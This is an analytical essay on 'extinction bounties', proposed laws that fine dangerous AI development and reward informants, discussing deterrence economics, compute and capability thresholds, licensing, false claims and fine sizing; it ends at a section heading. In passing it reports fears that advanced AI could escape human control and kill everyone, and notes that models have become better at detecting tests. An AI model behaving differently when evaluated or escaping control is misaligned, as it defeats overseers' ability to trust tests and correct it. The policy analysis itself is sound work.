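# Extinction bounties: fines and informant rewards as a way to stop dangerous AI development

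## What an extinction bounty is and where the idea came from

An extinction bounty is a proposed law against work that might cause human extinction. The law would name certain activities, such as training an AI model more powerful than any yet built, and set a very large fine for each. Anyone who proved in court that a person or company had broken the law would receive much or all of the fine as a reward. Few people could pay such a sum, so private insurers would guarantee it. Because an insurer could lose millions, it would have good reason to watch its clients. Extinction Bounties, the website that gave the scheme its name, also proposes fines for laboratories that try to make viruses more dangerous, but it focuses mainly on AI. No country has adopted such a law.

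Mostly specialists used to worry about the danger that extinction bounties are meant to address. Some AI researchers think that systems more capable than people could escape human control and kill everyone. According to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026), their estimates of the probability, which ran to 10 per cent, 20 per cent and sometimes much more, reached a mass audience in September 2026, when a resignation post by Jacob Coxon, a researcher at the AI company Anthropic, spread widely online.

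### Following the money

Extinction Bounties' *The Hook* explains the mechanism with a hypothetical town that fines people $1,000 for dropping a sweet wrapper on the pavement and gives the money to whoever reports the litterer first.

Suppose a man drops a wrapper on a street where his neighbour has mounted a $50 camera. She is the first to bring footage to court, and he is convicted and fined $1,000. He already had a $5-a-year insurance policy that covers 90 per cent of the fine for a first offence, so his insurer pays $900 and he pays the other $100. The neighbour receives the full $1,000, twenty times what her camera cost. The town has spent nothing on police, though it still needs a court.

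The money gives other people in the town reasons to act. Someone who catches ten litterers a month takes in $120,000 a year before expenses, so a few people will do it for a living and put cameras where no police officer would bother to stand. The insurer, by contrast, wants fewer convictions. It charges each customer $5 a year and could lose $900 on a conviction, so it breaks even only if courts convict no more than one customer in 180 each year. It will turn away people who look careless, or charge them more. In the story, the town's litter disappears within months. But the story is invented, and its central assumption, that paid hunters would catch nearly everyone, needs real evidence.

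The steps are the same for AI as for litter. A company secretly trains a model that the law forbids. One of its engineers copies the records of the training run and takes them to court. The court convicts the people involved, their insurers pay the fines, and the engineer collects the reward. Extinction Bounties' *The Goal* describes fines heavy enough to bankrupt an individual developer, with the reward going to the first person to expose the violation. That person could be a colleague, an intern or an outsider, and would count as a bounty hunter even if they don't do it professionally.

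Designs differ in who pays the hunter. In the littering story, the offender's side pays the fine directly to the hunter. The website adapts a much broader plan for criminal law by Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University. In that plan, which he describes in a set of lecture slides, *Privatizing Crime Detecting & Enforcing*, the insurer pays a fine, F, to the state, and the state pays the hunter a bounty, B. The fine helps fund the bounty and any compensation for victims, but lawmakers set F and B separately. The payout share, B/F, is therefore 1 in the littering story and can be far lower under Hanson's plan.

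### Why fine the work instead of the disaster

Most liability law applies only after someone has been hurt, when the victim can sue whoever was at fault for damages. After human extinction there would be no one left to sue and no court to hear the case, and even a much smaller catastrophe could cost more than any company owns. A penalty meant to prevent extinction therefore has to apply to the risky act itself, just as a fine for drunk driving applies even if the driver hits no one.

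Developers may need a threat to deter them, because the prospect of dying with everybody else may not be enough. *Incentives to create AI systems known to pose extinction risks* (AI Impacts, 2022), written primarily by Katja Grace, explains why with the example of a person deciding whether to deploy the largest model to date. The person thinks there is a 1 per cent chance that this model is the dangerous one. They value humanity's future a great deal, but less than ten times as much as their own career, so a 1 per cent risk to that future matters less to them than losing a tenth of their career. Calling off the project would hurt them more than that, so they go ahead, giving little weight to what several billion other people would lose.

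Economists call a cost that falls on others an externality, and competition makes this one worse. If the same person believes a rival will deploy a similar model anyway, stopping seems to prevent even less harm. An October 2025 article in Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, likewise argued that the companies building the most capable models underinvest in safety.

A fine adds a private cost to Grace's calculation. If it is large enough and likely enough, a person who would have risked humanity for the sake of a career must also risk that career. The threat also applies to people who do not mind the risk to humanity. Extinction Bounties' *Background Assumptions about Frontier AI Development* holds that many people sincerely think humanity ought to give way to AI. The site proposes penalizing them if they act without the consent of nearly everyone else, rather than trying to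 change their minds.

The same page contains a stronger premise, that it is almost certainly impossible to give a superintelligence (an AI far beyond human ability) goals compatible with human ones. This helps explain why the site leans towards fining developers for training any more powerful model, however careful they are. Someone who thinks the problem is hard but solvable could still want fines and rewards, but would probably attach them to a narrower offence, such as skipping a safety test.

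### From a parking ticket to private enforcement

The economics behind the scheme goes back to Gary Becker. In his Nobel lecture, *The Economic Way of Looking at Life* (1992), Becker recalls running late for a student's oral exam at Columbia University in the 1960s and having to choose between paying for a car park and parking illegally on the street. He compared the price of the car park with the size of the fine and his chance of getting one, and parked on the street. On the walk to the exam, it occurred to him that the city had probably made a similar calculation when it decided how often to inspect parked cars.

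Becker (1968), in *Crime and Punishment*, turned this into a general theory. A person commits an offence if it promises more than the other uses of their time. Let Y be the offender's income from the offence, *f* the punishment in money terms, *p* the probability of conviction, and *U* the value, or utility, that the person puts on a given income. The expected utility of offending is then

*p* · *U*(Y − *f*) + (1 − *p*) · *U*(Y).

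The first term covers the case where the offender is caught and pays the fine, and the second covers the case where the offender goes unpunished. Raising either *p* or *f* makes the offence less attractive. A $1,000 littering fine with a one-in-ten chance of conviction costs the litterer $100 on average, as does a $200 fine with a one-in-two chance of conviction.

Raising the fine, *f*, costs a government less than raising the chance of conviction, *p*, because it takes a vote in the legislature rather than more inspectors, police and courts. Becker pointed out that a state can therefore save money by catching fewer people and punishing each one more. He also reported that people with judicial experience commonly think the chance of conviction deters more than the severity of the sentence. In his Nobel lecture he accepted this for offenders who like taking risks. Some of the people who start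 AI companies may well be like this, and if so, a giant fine that nobody expects to pay would do little to stop them.

In Becker's account, fines also have an advantage over prison because somebody else gains what the offender loses, and that money can pay for detection. Becker and Stigler (1974) proposed using fines this way in *Law Enforcement, Malfeasance, and Compensation of Enforcers*. As Landes and Posner (1974) describe the plan in *The Private Enforcement of Law*, private individuals and firms would investigate and prosecute offences. An enforcer who won would keep the whole fine but would have to repay the defendant's legal costs after a loss, which discourages wild accusations. The plan also addressed corruption, because an official who earns the full fine by enforcing the law has no reason to take a smaller bribe for ignoring it.

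Paying private people to help enforce the law is an old practice. Landes and Posner note that for centuries Parliament and English towns paid bounties for convictions, and that the Crown split fines with the person who brought the case. England had no public prosecutors at the time. It gave the system up gradually during the nineteenth century.

Landes and Posner thought Becker and Stigler had claimed too much for private enforcement. A government may raise a fine so that it can spend less on catching people. But private enforcers who keep the fine spend more on catching people when it rises, because each conviction earns them more. That extra spending is mostly wasted on an offense like littering, but it could be what a government wants for an activity that might kill everyone. This is one reason the idea looks better suited to preventing extinction than to preventing ordinary crime.

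### Hanson's plan for all of criminal law

Hanson (2018), in *Privately Enforced & Punished Crime*, combined fines, insurance and private enforcement. Legislatures would still define crimes and courts would decide guilt, but private parties would handle nearly everything in between.

The plan has three parts. First, everyone would have to carry insurance against legal penalties, with cover of at least a few million dollars. Second, because every defendant would have an insurer able to pay, cash fines could replace prison for almost all crimes. The main exception is going without insurance. Third, bounty hunters would replace police and prosecutors. A hunter would pay to gather evidence and argue the case, and would collect a bounty if the defendant was convicted.

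Hanson's proposal was aimed at police misconduct. He argued that officers protect one another because a single employer runs all enforcement, and he expected this to stop once any hunter could earn a large sum by convicting another enforcer. He also gave insurers and clients wide freedom to bargain. A client might accept monitoring or a curfew, or agree in advance to prison, exile or even death on conviction. He had no settled view on some practical matters, including how far hunters might intrude on people's privacy. He said the proposal was not especially original and left it to historians to decide who deserved credit.

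In a follow-up post, *Bounty Hunter Blackmail*, Hanson (2019) calls the design a "fine-insured bounty" system. He argues that the fine should be much larger than the bounty, since the fine has to reflect the harm of the crime as well as the cost of catching the criminal.

### The turn to AI

Extinction Bounties' *Intellectual History of Fine-Insured Bounties* credits a post on LessWrong, a discussion site where AI risk is a frequent subject, with applying the idea to AI. In the post, published on 2 April 2023, a user called "Virtual Instinct" asked what would happen if Arkansas fined anyone who tried to advance AI $1,000 and gave the money to whoever turned them in. Virtual Instinct, who cheerfully called the scheme hare-brained, did not have $1,000 to spare and so would stay out of AI. Virtual Instinct would also avoid joining a laboratory, because each new colleague would be another possible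 informer and would increase the informer's reward. In a laboratory of fifty people, one employee who reported everybody could collect about $50,000.

The argument doesn't depend on the $1,000 figure, and the post recommends going far higher if the danger is real. The post also suggests evidence insurers could use to set premiums before anyone has proof. They might charge more to a person with a record of buying large numbers of GPUs, the chips used to train AI models, as they do to a driver with a record of running red lights.

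The idea's later history is sparsely documented, and the dates are slightly unclear. A report on extinction bounties, drafted with an AI tool, appeared in April 2025 and refers to a 2022 essay. The website's history lists a 2022 essay on a personal blog separately from the 2023 LessWrong post, so 2022 and 2023 are probably the dates of two different texts. The website is published under a pseudonym, and Extinction Bounties' *Request for anonymity* asks readers not to look for the people behind it.

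Extinction Bounties applies Hanson's system to only a handful of technologies. It argues that enforcement this strong would be oppressive in daily life, where people benefit when an officer gives a warning or looks away, and that only a danger on the scale of extinction justifies it. It adds that governments could agree on a short list of forbidden acts far more easily than on a shared criminal code, because nobody wants extinction or lobbies for it.

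That last argument is weak. It is hard to reconcile with the site's assumption that many people would welcome humanity's replacement by AI. Also, people who all dread extinction can still disagree about whether the next AI model risks causing it, and a government would have to settle that question before fining anyone.

Extinction Bounties also loosens parts of Hanson's design. Its page *The Forward* allows insurance to be legally voluntary, provided that reputable employers insist on it. Another page, *What if someone cannot pay an extinction bounty they are guilty for?*, proposes ordinary jail for convicted people who cannot pay. Several pages are unfinished, including the one that applies the scheme to AI, and the site presents the whole scheme as theory that would need "statutory authority" before anyone could use it.

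Outside the website and a few forum posts, hardly anyone has discussed extinction bounties. Legislatures, by contrast, are already considering AI informants. *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues, 2026) examines a bill before the US Congress that would protect employees who report dangers at AI companies. *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office from 30 Case Studies* (2026) comes closest to testing the reward idea. It draws on the legal scholar Givati's finding that the best reward rises with how much the wrongdoer gains by breaking the law and how much the informant personally loses by reporting it, and it argues that both are unusually high in AI. But it would keep the reward below the penalty so that informant and offender cannot profit by working together, and a scheme that pays the hunter the entire fine does not meet that condition.

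## What would count as a violation, and who would verify it

Lawmakers would have to define the offence before any court could award a bounty. No court could punish anyone after an extinction, so the offence has to be something a developer does beforehand, such as starting a certain kind of training run.

This makes the trial simpler. The court would have to decide whether the forbidden act took place and whether the defendant took part in it, but not whether the defendant's model could have killed everyone. Lawmakers would have roughly answered that question when they chose which act to forbid. How hard the court's job is depends on how they describe the act.

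Under the Extinction Bounties proposal, existing models and products built on them would stay legal, including systems in which many AI agents work together. Training an underlying model more powerful than the current state of the art is "probably fine-worthy", and the site says the details should probably stay "a little fuzzy". But elsewhere it describes a "precise scope" in which only listed practices trigger the bounty. The 2023 LessWrong post, *Fine-insured bounties as AI deterrent*, was looser than either, with a fine for anyone "attempting to push the state of AI forward" that could cover a chip designer or a university lecturer.

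There is no settled definition of which AI development would count as a violation. Lawmakers could define violations by the computing power used to build a model, what the model can do, the developer's size, or whether the work is licensed.

### Training compute

Developers measure the computation in a training run in floating-point operations, single steps of arithmetic such as an addition. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies to models trained with more than 10^26 (a 1 followed by 26 zeros) of these operations. According to La Nación's *Artificial Intelligence Act*, the law covers a developer as soon as it begins training such a model. New York's RAISE Act has the same threshold. When the Future of Privacy Forum compared the two laws in its *TFAIA RAISE Act Comparison Chart* (2025), they differed slightly. California's also counted the computation a developer spends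 on later modifications, and New York's had a clause on distillation, in which a developer trains a smaller model on the outputs of a larger one.

To prove a violation, an informant would need to show how many chips ran, how fast and for how long. Suppose the limit is 10^26 operations and 25,000 chips each perform 400 trillion useful operations a second. Together they perform 10^19 a second and reach the limit after 10 million seconds, or about 116 days. The defence could dispute any of these figures, for example by arguing that the chips sat idle half the time and the run therefore reached only half the limit.

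The developer's engineers have the records that would show whether a violation occurred, and a company that rents out the chips has some of them, but outsiders can see much less. *Extinction Bounties* says that buying chips and hiring staff leave "heat signatures", and very large runs are hard to hide. A researcher quoted in Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* estimated in 2025 that a run of 10^27 operations would take at least 200,000 chips. But someone looking at a data centre from the road can't tell whether its chips are training a new model or answering customers' questions.

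A bigger problem is that the number of operations used to train a model has become a poor guide to how powerful it is. In December 2026, Anthropic's chief science officer disclosed in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) that most of the Claude models the company released that year had been trained with fewer than 10^26 operations. A ban on training runs above that number would have missed these models, some of which had advanced the frontier. Kaplan added that public estimates of their training compute had typically been too high, so a bounty hunter who relied on such estimates could have wrongly accused Anthropic of exceeding the limit.

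Cravath's *Beyond FLOPs* (2026) gives two reasons why compute thresholds become outdated. Distillation can reproduce powerful abilities with a fraction of the computation, and newer designs also save computation by using only part of the model for each input. Even within one company, more computation does not always mean a better model. GPT-5 used less computation than GPT-4.5 in pretraining, the first and usually largest stage of training, according to estimates reported by Transformer.

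If lawmakers lowered the limit, they would catch more developers who are nowhere near the frontier. EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* reported that Sacks, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, made this objection to a proposed threshold of 10^25. He associated leading models with roughly 10^27 operations. Four days later, Kaplan disclosed that most of Anthropic's 2026 models used less than a tenth of that. Legislatures would depend on developers for such figures to keep their thresholds up to date.

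### Measured capabilities

Lawmakers could instead forbid models that score above a certain level on tests. This comes closer to the danger, but nobody can test a model before it exists, so a developer might not know that it had broken the law until after it had built the model.

Pretraining loss might give an earlier warning. It measures how badly a model predicts text after pretraining, so lower is better. In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed that laboratories adopt common limits based on loss and other measurements. Kaplan agreed that loss helps researchers forecast a model's strength but pointed out that it leaves out reinforcement learning, the later stage in which a model learns tasks such as writing code and solving science problems.

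A limit on loss would have stopped OpenAI's GPT-4.5 before the more capable o3. According to IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议* (2026), a Chinese news report on Kaplan's post, GPT-4o, o1 and o3 had almost identical losses, between 0.902 and about 0.904, but scored 127, 142.5 and 149 on Anthropic's internal capability index. GPT-4.5 had a much lower loss, 0.876, but scored only 137.

These figures also make it harder to apply the distinction Extinction Bounties draws between more powerful models and products built on existing ones. If a company uses reinforcement learning to make a legal model far more capable, a prosecutor could call the result a more powerful model and the company could call it a product, and the site's wording would support either reading.

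Developers can also influence the measurements. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, notes that loss depends on the text a developer uses and how its software splits that text into units, which makes companies hard to compare. Kaplan prefers a mix of measures, including tests after training and outside auditors who work within the company. But he warns that models have become better at detecting tests, which makes good results harder to trust.

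The company holds most of the evidence about capabilities. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, had unusual access when it studied how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. It worked with about 11 weeks of internal data and interviewed employees, according to Boston 25 News' *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026), and it concluded that the company's public risk report had understated the acceleration. Yet in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, much of which METR said had several plausible interpretations. A bounty hunter would usually have less evidence than METR did, and would face a defendant with a lot of money at stake.

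### Size, spending and licences

A company's size is much easier to prove, because accountants and tax authorities already have the figures. SB 53 reserves its main duties for developers that pass the compute threshold and have more than $500 million in annual revenue. Developers that pass only the compute threshold have lighter duties, according to an analysis by the California Assembly. The 2025 text of New York's law instead applied to developers that had spent more than $100 million on computation for frontier models. The amended law takes effect in January 2027 and will apply its main duties to developers with more than $500 million in revenue, as California's does.

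These laws mostly require paperwork, and revenue is a sensible guide to which companies can afford it. But revenue would be a bad test for which companies a ban on risking human extinction should cover. A new laboratory with billions from investors may have no revenue, and an established one could move its riskiest work into a separate company. A spending threshold would cover the new laboratory, but it would become outdated as training became cheaper.

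Under a licensing law, an agency would examine each planned training run and decide whether it was too dangerous, so the court would not have to answer that question, which is the hardest one. The offence would be starting a run without a licence. A bounty hunter would need to prove only that a run took place and that no licence covered it. The agency's register would show whether there was a licence, so the hunter could concentrate on finding evidence of the run.

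SB 53 and the RAISE Act don't require anyone to get permission before training a model, but some recent proposals come closer to requiring it. The Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) recommends independent checks at every stage of development, including training, and a power to cap the use of AI to design its own successors. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wants federal law to require a risk assessment before each training run. UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026) reports that, under the plan, independent assessors would work inside AI companies with the same access as employees.

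Assessors like these could supply important evidence that outsiders lack. When Anthropic announced in November 2026 that it had postponed a training run, Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* objected that nobody outside the company would be able to see when the run began. An unlicensed run would be just as hard to see. A company could also describe a large run as a set of small experiments, so the law would still need a compute limit below which nobody needs a licence, and would have to count the combined compute of related runs towards that limit.

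Licensing requires a capable public agency, a need that Extinction Bounties was meant to avoid. It also requires assessors who are independent enough to displease the companies. Rif Saurous of METR told a California Senate hearing that auditors feel "soft pressure" to stay on good terms with AI laboratories, according to CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*. The governor's advisers suggested that state officials could assign the auditors instead of letting companies hire them.

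Even so, a licence with a fairly low compute limit looks like the best of these triggers. The agency could update the licence conditions as training methods changed, and a court would have a narrow question to answer.

### Which court, and how certain it must be

Extinction Bounties would leave trials to local courts, which would need a standard of proof. In an American civil case the claimant usually has to show that a claim is more likely true than false, while in a criminal case the prosecution has to prove guilt beyond reasonable doubt. Extinction Bounties regards dangerous AI development as a crime, compares the companies to drug cartels and mentions prison, which suggests the criminal standard. But private hunters can't search an office or seize a computer as the police can, so they would often struggle to meet that standard.

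California's recommendations separate the power to stop a model from the power to punish its developer. Officials could halt a model if they had compelling evidence of an imminent catastrophe, according to UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*. The order would take effect at once, and the developer could then challenge it in court. An extinction bounty law could similarly set a lower standard of evidence for pausing a suspicious training run than for imposing the fine, because a mistaken pause is easier to reverse. The developer can restart the run, but it is much harder to recover $10 million from a bounty hunter who has already spent it.

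If a jury decided these cases, it would have to follow arguments about chip use and test scores. It would normally hear them in public, and the records might help other developers build the same model. A specialist court with technical advisers could study the records in private. The advisers would need protection from the pressure that Saurous described, perhaps by having the state choose and pay them.

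### Vague rules and huge fines

A vague law can deter people from work that lawmakers never meant to forbid. *Incentives to Comply with Uncertain Legal Standards* (Calfee and Craswell, 1985) analyzes when this happens, and the pair returned to the subject in *Deterrence and Uncertain Legal Standards* (1986). They found that uncertainty has two opposing effects. The chance of escaping punishment gives people less reason to be careful, but they may take more care than the law intended if doing so makes conviction less likely.

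Their model is easy to apply to a fixed fine, F. Let x be how far a researcher goes towards forbidden work, V(x) what the researcher gains from it, and *p*(x) the probability that a court will find that the work went too far. The researcher's expected gain is

V(x) − *p*(x) · F.

If everyone knows exactly where the legal limit is and courts make no mistakes, the probability of conviction, *p*(x), is zero up to the limit. The researcher can then safely go right up to it, however large the fine. If the limit is vague, *p*(x) rises gradually, so staying a little further back makes conviction a little less likely. The larger the fine, the more the researcher gains by staying further back.

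A fine would produce the right amount of caution if it equalled

F = H′(x\*) / *p*′(x\*),

where x\* is the best level of activity for society as a whole, H′ is the extra harm from going slightly further, and *p*′ is the extra chance of conviction. With a larger fine than this, people hold back too much.

The deterrent effect can be large even when the risk of conviction is small. Suppose a safety project is worth $200,000 to the person running it, and a lawyer estimates a 1 per cent chance that a court will call it covered work. If the fine is $50 million, the expected fine is $500,000, so the project isn't worth doing unless the chance of conviction falls below 0.4 per cent. Constitutional limits might stop a court from imposing the full fine, but a cautious researcher may not want to be the first to test them.

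Safety researchers are especially exposed to fines because they often have to train models themselves. They may retrain a model to remove a dangerous behaviour, or deliberately build a flawed one to see whether their tests detect the flaw. Extinction Bounties' *The Catches* concedes that a large fine and a poorly defined offence could discourage this work, but argues that careful drafting can deter reckless development while protecting legitimate research.

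That reply is reasonable, but it fits badly with the advice to leave the details fuzzy. The best argument for some fuzziness is that developers will work right up to any precise limit, and they could achieve a lot below a limit of 10^26. Someone who thinks the next model could kill everyone may also be glad if people stay well below the limit.

*Probabilistic Compliance*, a later article on uncertain law, gives this argument limited support. It finds that the market for legal advice tends to reduce compliance over time, and that a regulator can respond either by clarifying the law or by reminding people that it is still unclear. But it also finds that people tend to comply more when they are less uncertain. It concludes that higher damages should make up for undetected violations, but not for doubts about what the law means.

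A regulator could keep the outer boundary of the ban flexible and still protect safety research by publishing a list of work that is always legal and ruling on doubtful projects in advance. This would work best alongside a licensing system, since the same agency could issue the licences, maintain the list and make the rulings.

### False accusations

Large rewards attract bad claims as well as good ones. When Hanson's plan was discussed on his blog, Overcoming Bias, one reader recalled that ancient Greece had rewarded accusers, with such bad results that "sycophant", the word for these accusers, is still an insult. Another participant replied that salaried detectives and prosecutors also have reasons to accuse innocent people, and can collude more easily. That is a fair point, but the state employs a limited number of prosecutors, whereas anyone could become a bounty hunter.

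To deter weak claims, *Extinction Bounties* relies first on paying hunters only after a conviction. The US Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates financial markets, has a similar rule: it pays informants a share of the penalties it collects, so a useless tip earns nothing. Even so, the agency was receiving more than 50 tips a day when Schneier and Sanders described it as overwhelmed by tips it could do little with (*AI and the SEC Whistleblower Program*, 2024). Filing a weak claim was free, and they expected AI to make such claims even easier to produce. They also warned that companies could use tips to attack competitors.

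AI has already caused this problem in bug bounty programmes, which pay people who find security flaws in software. In *Bug Bounty Submissions Should Require Deposits*, Cohen reports that his company's engineers have spent a lot of time on worthless AI-written reports. Few people bothered to write a report by hand if it had only a 1 per cent chance of being right, but with AI they can send hundreds. Cohen proposes a deposit of about $100, which the company would return to anyone who made an honest attempt.

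A $100 deposit would do very little to discourage weak claims when the bounty is $10 million, the figure in one of the Extinction Bounties examples. Leaving aside other costs, a claim with better than a one-in-100,000 chance of success would still be worth filing. To discourage claims with less than a 1 per cent chance, the deposit would have to be about $100,000. Few interns could pay that, yet an intern might have the best evidence. Refunds for honest mistakes would help only people who could afford the deposit in the first place. A cheaper safeguard is for an official to review the evidence first and require a large deposit only if it looks weak.

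Lawmakers could also penalise bad claims after the trial. Becker and Stigler's rule that a losing claimant repays the defendant's legal costs would restrain people with money, but a bounty hunter with no assets could ignore it. Very harsh penalties would scare off honest informants whose evidence might turn out to be incomplete. It makes sense to have anyone who loses a hopeless case pay the defendant's costs, and to reserve heavier punishment for people who lie or forge records.

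Screening matters because even an accurate court convicts many innocent people when most accusations are false. Suppose hunters file 5,000 accusations, of which only 100 are true, and the court convicts 95 per cent of the guilty defendants and 1 per cent of the innocent ones. It convicts 95 guilty people and 49 of the 4,900 innocent ones, so about a third of its 144 convictions are wrong.

If AI-written claims raise the total to 50,000 while the number of true accusations stays at 100, the same court convicts 499 innocent people and 95 guilty ones. If an official first removes all but 100 of the false claims, the court convicts one innocent person and still convicts 95 guilty ones.

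A stricter standard of proof would also help. Suppose the court in the original example convicts only 80 per cent of the guilty but cuts its error rate for innocent defendants to 0.1 per cent. It then convicts 80 guilty people and about five innocent ones. Fifteen more offenders escape than before, but 44 fewer innocent people face a ruinous fine. Some people the court clears will still suffer. An engineer, for example, may pay higher insurance premiums after a false accusation.

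## How large the fine and the reward should be

Lawmakers would have to put a figure on the fine, and Hanson has a rule for choosing it. In *Bounty Hunter Blackmail* he sets the fine for a crime at the harm that one more such crime would do to society, divided by the chance of catching it, plus the cost of enforcement. Leaving out the enforcement cost for now, the rule is

F = H / *p*,

where H is the expected harm from one more offence and *p* is the probability of conviction.

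Dividing by *p* makes up for the offenders who escape. Suppose a factory owner can save money by dumping waste that does $10,000 of damage, and courts convict one dumper in four. With a $10,000 fine, dumping costs the owner only $2,500 on average. A $40,000 fine raises the average cost to $10,000, which matches the damage, so the owner will dump the waste only if that saves more than $10,000. If the owner has insurance, the insurer pays the fine and charges for the risk, so together they bear the cost of the harm. Hanson concludes that the state could then let them decide how to prevent the crime, because they would pay for any failure.

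The rule requires an estimate of *p*, which is difficult because nobody has a count of undiscovered crimes. In his lecture slides, Hanson suggests an experiment in which a country would divide itself into about 100 regions and, every ten years or so, pick one at random and sharply reduce privacy there. Prediction markets would estimate how much more crime is discovered in a region with so little privacy, and so how much normally goes undiscovered. This might work for burglary, but it would work badly for frontier AI because only a few companies could commit the offence.

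### Putting a price on extinction

Extinction Bounties' *How large should an extinction bounty be?* starts its calculation from the value of a statistical life, which governments use to decide how much to spend on safety. This value reflects what people will pay to avoid small risks. If 100,000 people would each pay $100 to avoid a one-in-100,000 chance of death, together they would pay $10 million to prevent one expected death. Major US agencies use figures between about $7 million and $14 million, and the site uses $10 million.

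Multiplying that by the 8.2 billion people now alive gives $82 quadrillion, so an activity with a one-in-a-million chance of killing everyone does $82 billion of expected harm. The table gives the site's figures for this risk and three larger ones, along with the fine that Hanson's rule would require if courts convicted one offender in ten.

| Chance of extinction | Expected harm | Fine if *p* is 10 per cent |
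|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000,000 | $82 billion | $820 billion |
| 1 in 10,000 | $8.2 trillion | $82 trillion |
| 1 in 100 | $820 trillion | $8.2 quadrillion |
| 1 in 10 | $8.2 quadrillion | $82 quadrillion |

The world produces far less than $820 trillion in a year. The site still treats these sums as a lower bound, because they leave out everyone who would have been born later.

The chance of extinction matters much more here than the value placed on a life. The agencies' figures differ by a factor of about two, while the risks in the table differ by a factor of 100,000. Nobody can say which row is right. According to Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026), there is no scientific way to work out the odds, and people who quote a probability of "doom" don't all mean extinction.

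Surveys of experts narrow the range only a little. In mid-2026, AI experts surveyed for the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* estimated the chance that AI would cause a catastrophe by 2100 that killed more than a tenth of humanity within five years. Their median estimate was 2 per cent if AI progress is slow and 10 per cent if it is rapid. At $10 million a life, the death of a tenth of humanity costs $8.2 quadrillion, so the expected harm is $164 trillion if progress is slow and $820 trillion if it is rapid.

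Even a reliable forecast of this kind would not be enough to set the fine, because it covers all AI development for the rest of the century, while Hanson's rule is based on the risk added by one more violation. If a thousand people worked on a forbidden training run, lawmakers would also have to divide the harm among them. Splitting $82 billion equally would come to $82 million each, but an intern and a chief executive would not contribute equally to the run.

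### A fine just large enough to deter

Extinction Bounties accepts that nobody could credibly impose the theoretical fine of $82 billion and falls back on about $1 million per person. It argues that the smaller fine would still deter a gifted teenager choosing a career, who has plenty of other good options. Extinction Bounties' *The Gist* concedes that a seven-figure fine is too small for the harm, but gives deterrence as the main aim. Elsewhere, Extinction Bounties still promises fines "calibrated to match the potential societal harm", so the proposal includes both fines set to deter and fines set to match the harm.

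The smaller fine has a better justification than the teenager. Cooter (1999), in *Punitive Damages, Social Norms, and Economic Analysis*, separates acts that society permits at a price from acts that it forbids. A company may be free to create a nuisance as long as it compensates the neighbours, but nobody may commit fraud, even if they are willing to pay for it. Payment for a permitted act should equal the victim's loss. To deter a forbidden one, the penalty only has to exceed what the offender gains. If G is that gain, and courts convict with probability *p*, the fine has to satisfy

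F > G / *p*.

The fine needed to deter someone depends on what they gain by breaking the law and how likely they are to be convicted. Lawmakers need to consider the chance of extinction when they decide what to forbid, but not when they set the fine. Suppose breaking the law is worth $500,000 to someone. If the chance of conviction is 90 per cent, any fine above about $556,000 is enough to deter them, and $1 million leaves a comfortable margin. If the chance is 10 per cent, the fine has to exceed $5 million. The $1 million figure therefore depends heavily on the prediction in Extinction Bounties that bounty hunters would drive detection close to 100 per cent. It could also be too low for some researchers, who may gain far more than $500,000.

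A company might also pay a single fine and carry on. Extinction Bounties rules out any "refractory period", a time after one conviction when the offender is safe from another, because someone might happily lose $1 million in exchange for months or years of secret work. Hunters would name the dates of the offence and could return with fresh evidence if the work continued. At the extreme, each person would owe $1 million a day. A thousand people who worked for 82 days would then owe $82 billion in total, which is also the site's figure for a one-in-a-million risk of extinction.

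Members of Congress have also proposed daily fines for AI companies, though much smaller ones. The *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*, a bill from Senators Hawley and Blumenthal, would require developers of advanced systems to take part in a federal testing programme, with a fine of at least $1 million for each day of a violation. *House Lawmakers Introduce Bipartisan AI Kill Switch Bill*, from Rep. Lieu's office, describes penalties of up to $2 million a day, or $20 million a day for defying an emergency shutdown order. Both bills place duties mainly on the company. Fining each of a thousand employees $1 million a day would come to $1 billion a day, fifty times the highest of these penalties.

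If hunters receive a share of each daily fine, they have a reason to delay reporting. An engineer with proof of a secret training run could report it today, or keep collecting evidence for 100 days and claim 100 times as much. Landes and Posner describe the same temptation for an enforcer who could stop a crime early but earns more once the criminal has finished. They expect the fear that somebody else will act first to limit this temptation, but that fear is weak if only one person has the evidence. Delay is also especially harmful when the offence is training a dangerous model. Lawmakers could let the fine grow daily but pay the hunter a fixed sum.

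A flat fine can also fail to deter if it is set slightly too low, a weakness that Hanson's rule avoids. Polinsky and Shavell (1993), in *Should Liability Be Based on the Harm to the Victim*, consider someone who would gain $1,000 from a harmful act. If a court underestimates the gain and takes only $950, the person does it and keeps $50, whether the victim loses $2,000 or $200,000. A penalty based on harm leaves much more room for error, because a court can badly underestimate a $200,000 loss and still charge far more than $1,000.

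They tested this with a hypothetical population of a million people whose gains and harms each ranged from $1 to $100. When courts could be wrong by up to $1 about either amount, gain-based penalties lost 32 per cent of the benefit of a perfect system, while harm-based penalties lost less than 1 per cent. Harm-based penalties lost only 4 per cent even when courts could be wrong by up to $25 about harm.

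A flat $1 million fine fails in the same way as one tailored to each offender's gain, because it doesn't rise with the risk. A founder who expects to make $1 billion from a forbidden model will pay the fine whether the risk of extinction is one in a million or one in ten. Someone who has decided to break the law would owe the same for a reckless training run as for a careful one, and their insurer would have no financial reason to prefer the careful run unless it was less likely to lead to a conviction.

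Since no one can collect a fine equal to the full harm, the practical approach is to set the fine well above the largest gain lawmakers think plausible, and to raise it for worse violations. For instance, they could fine founders more than junior staff, and set a higher fine for a run that used ten times the permitted computing power than for one that slightly exceeded the limit.

### How much of it the hunter should receive

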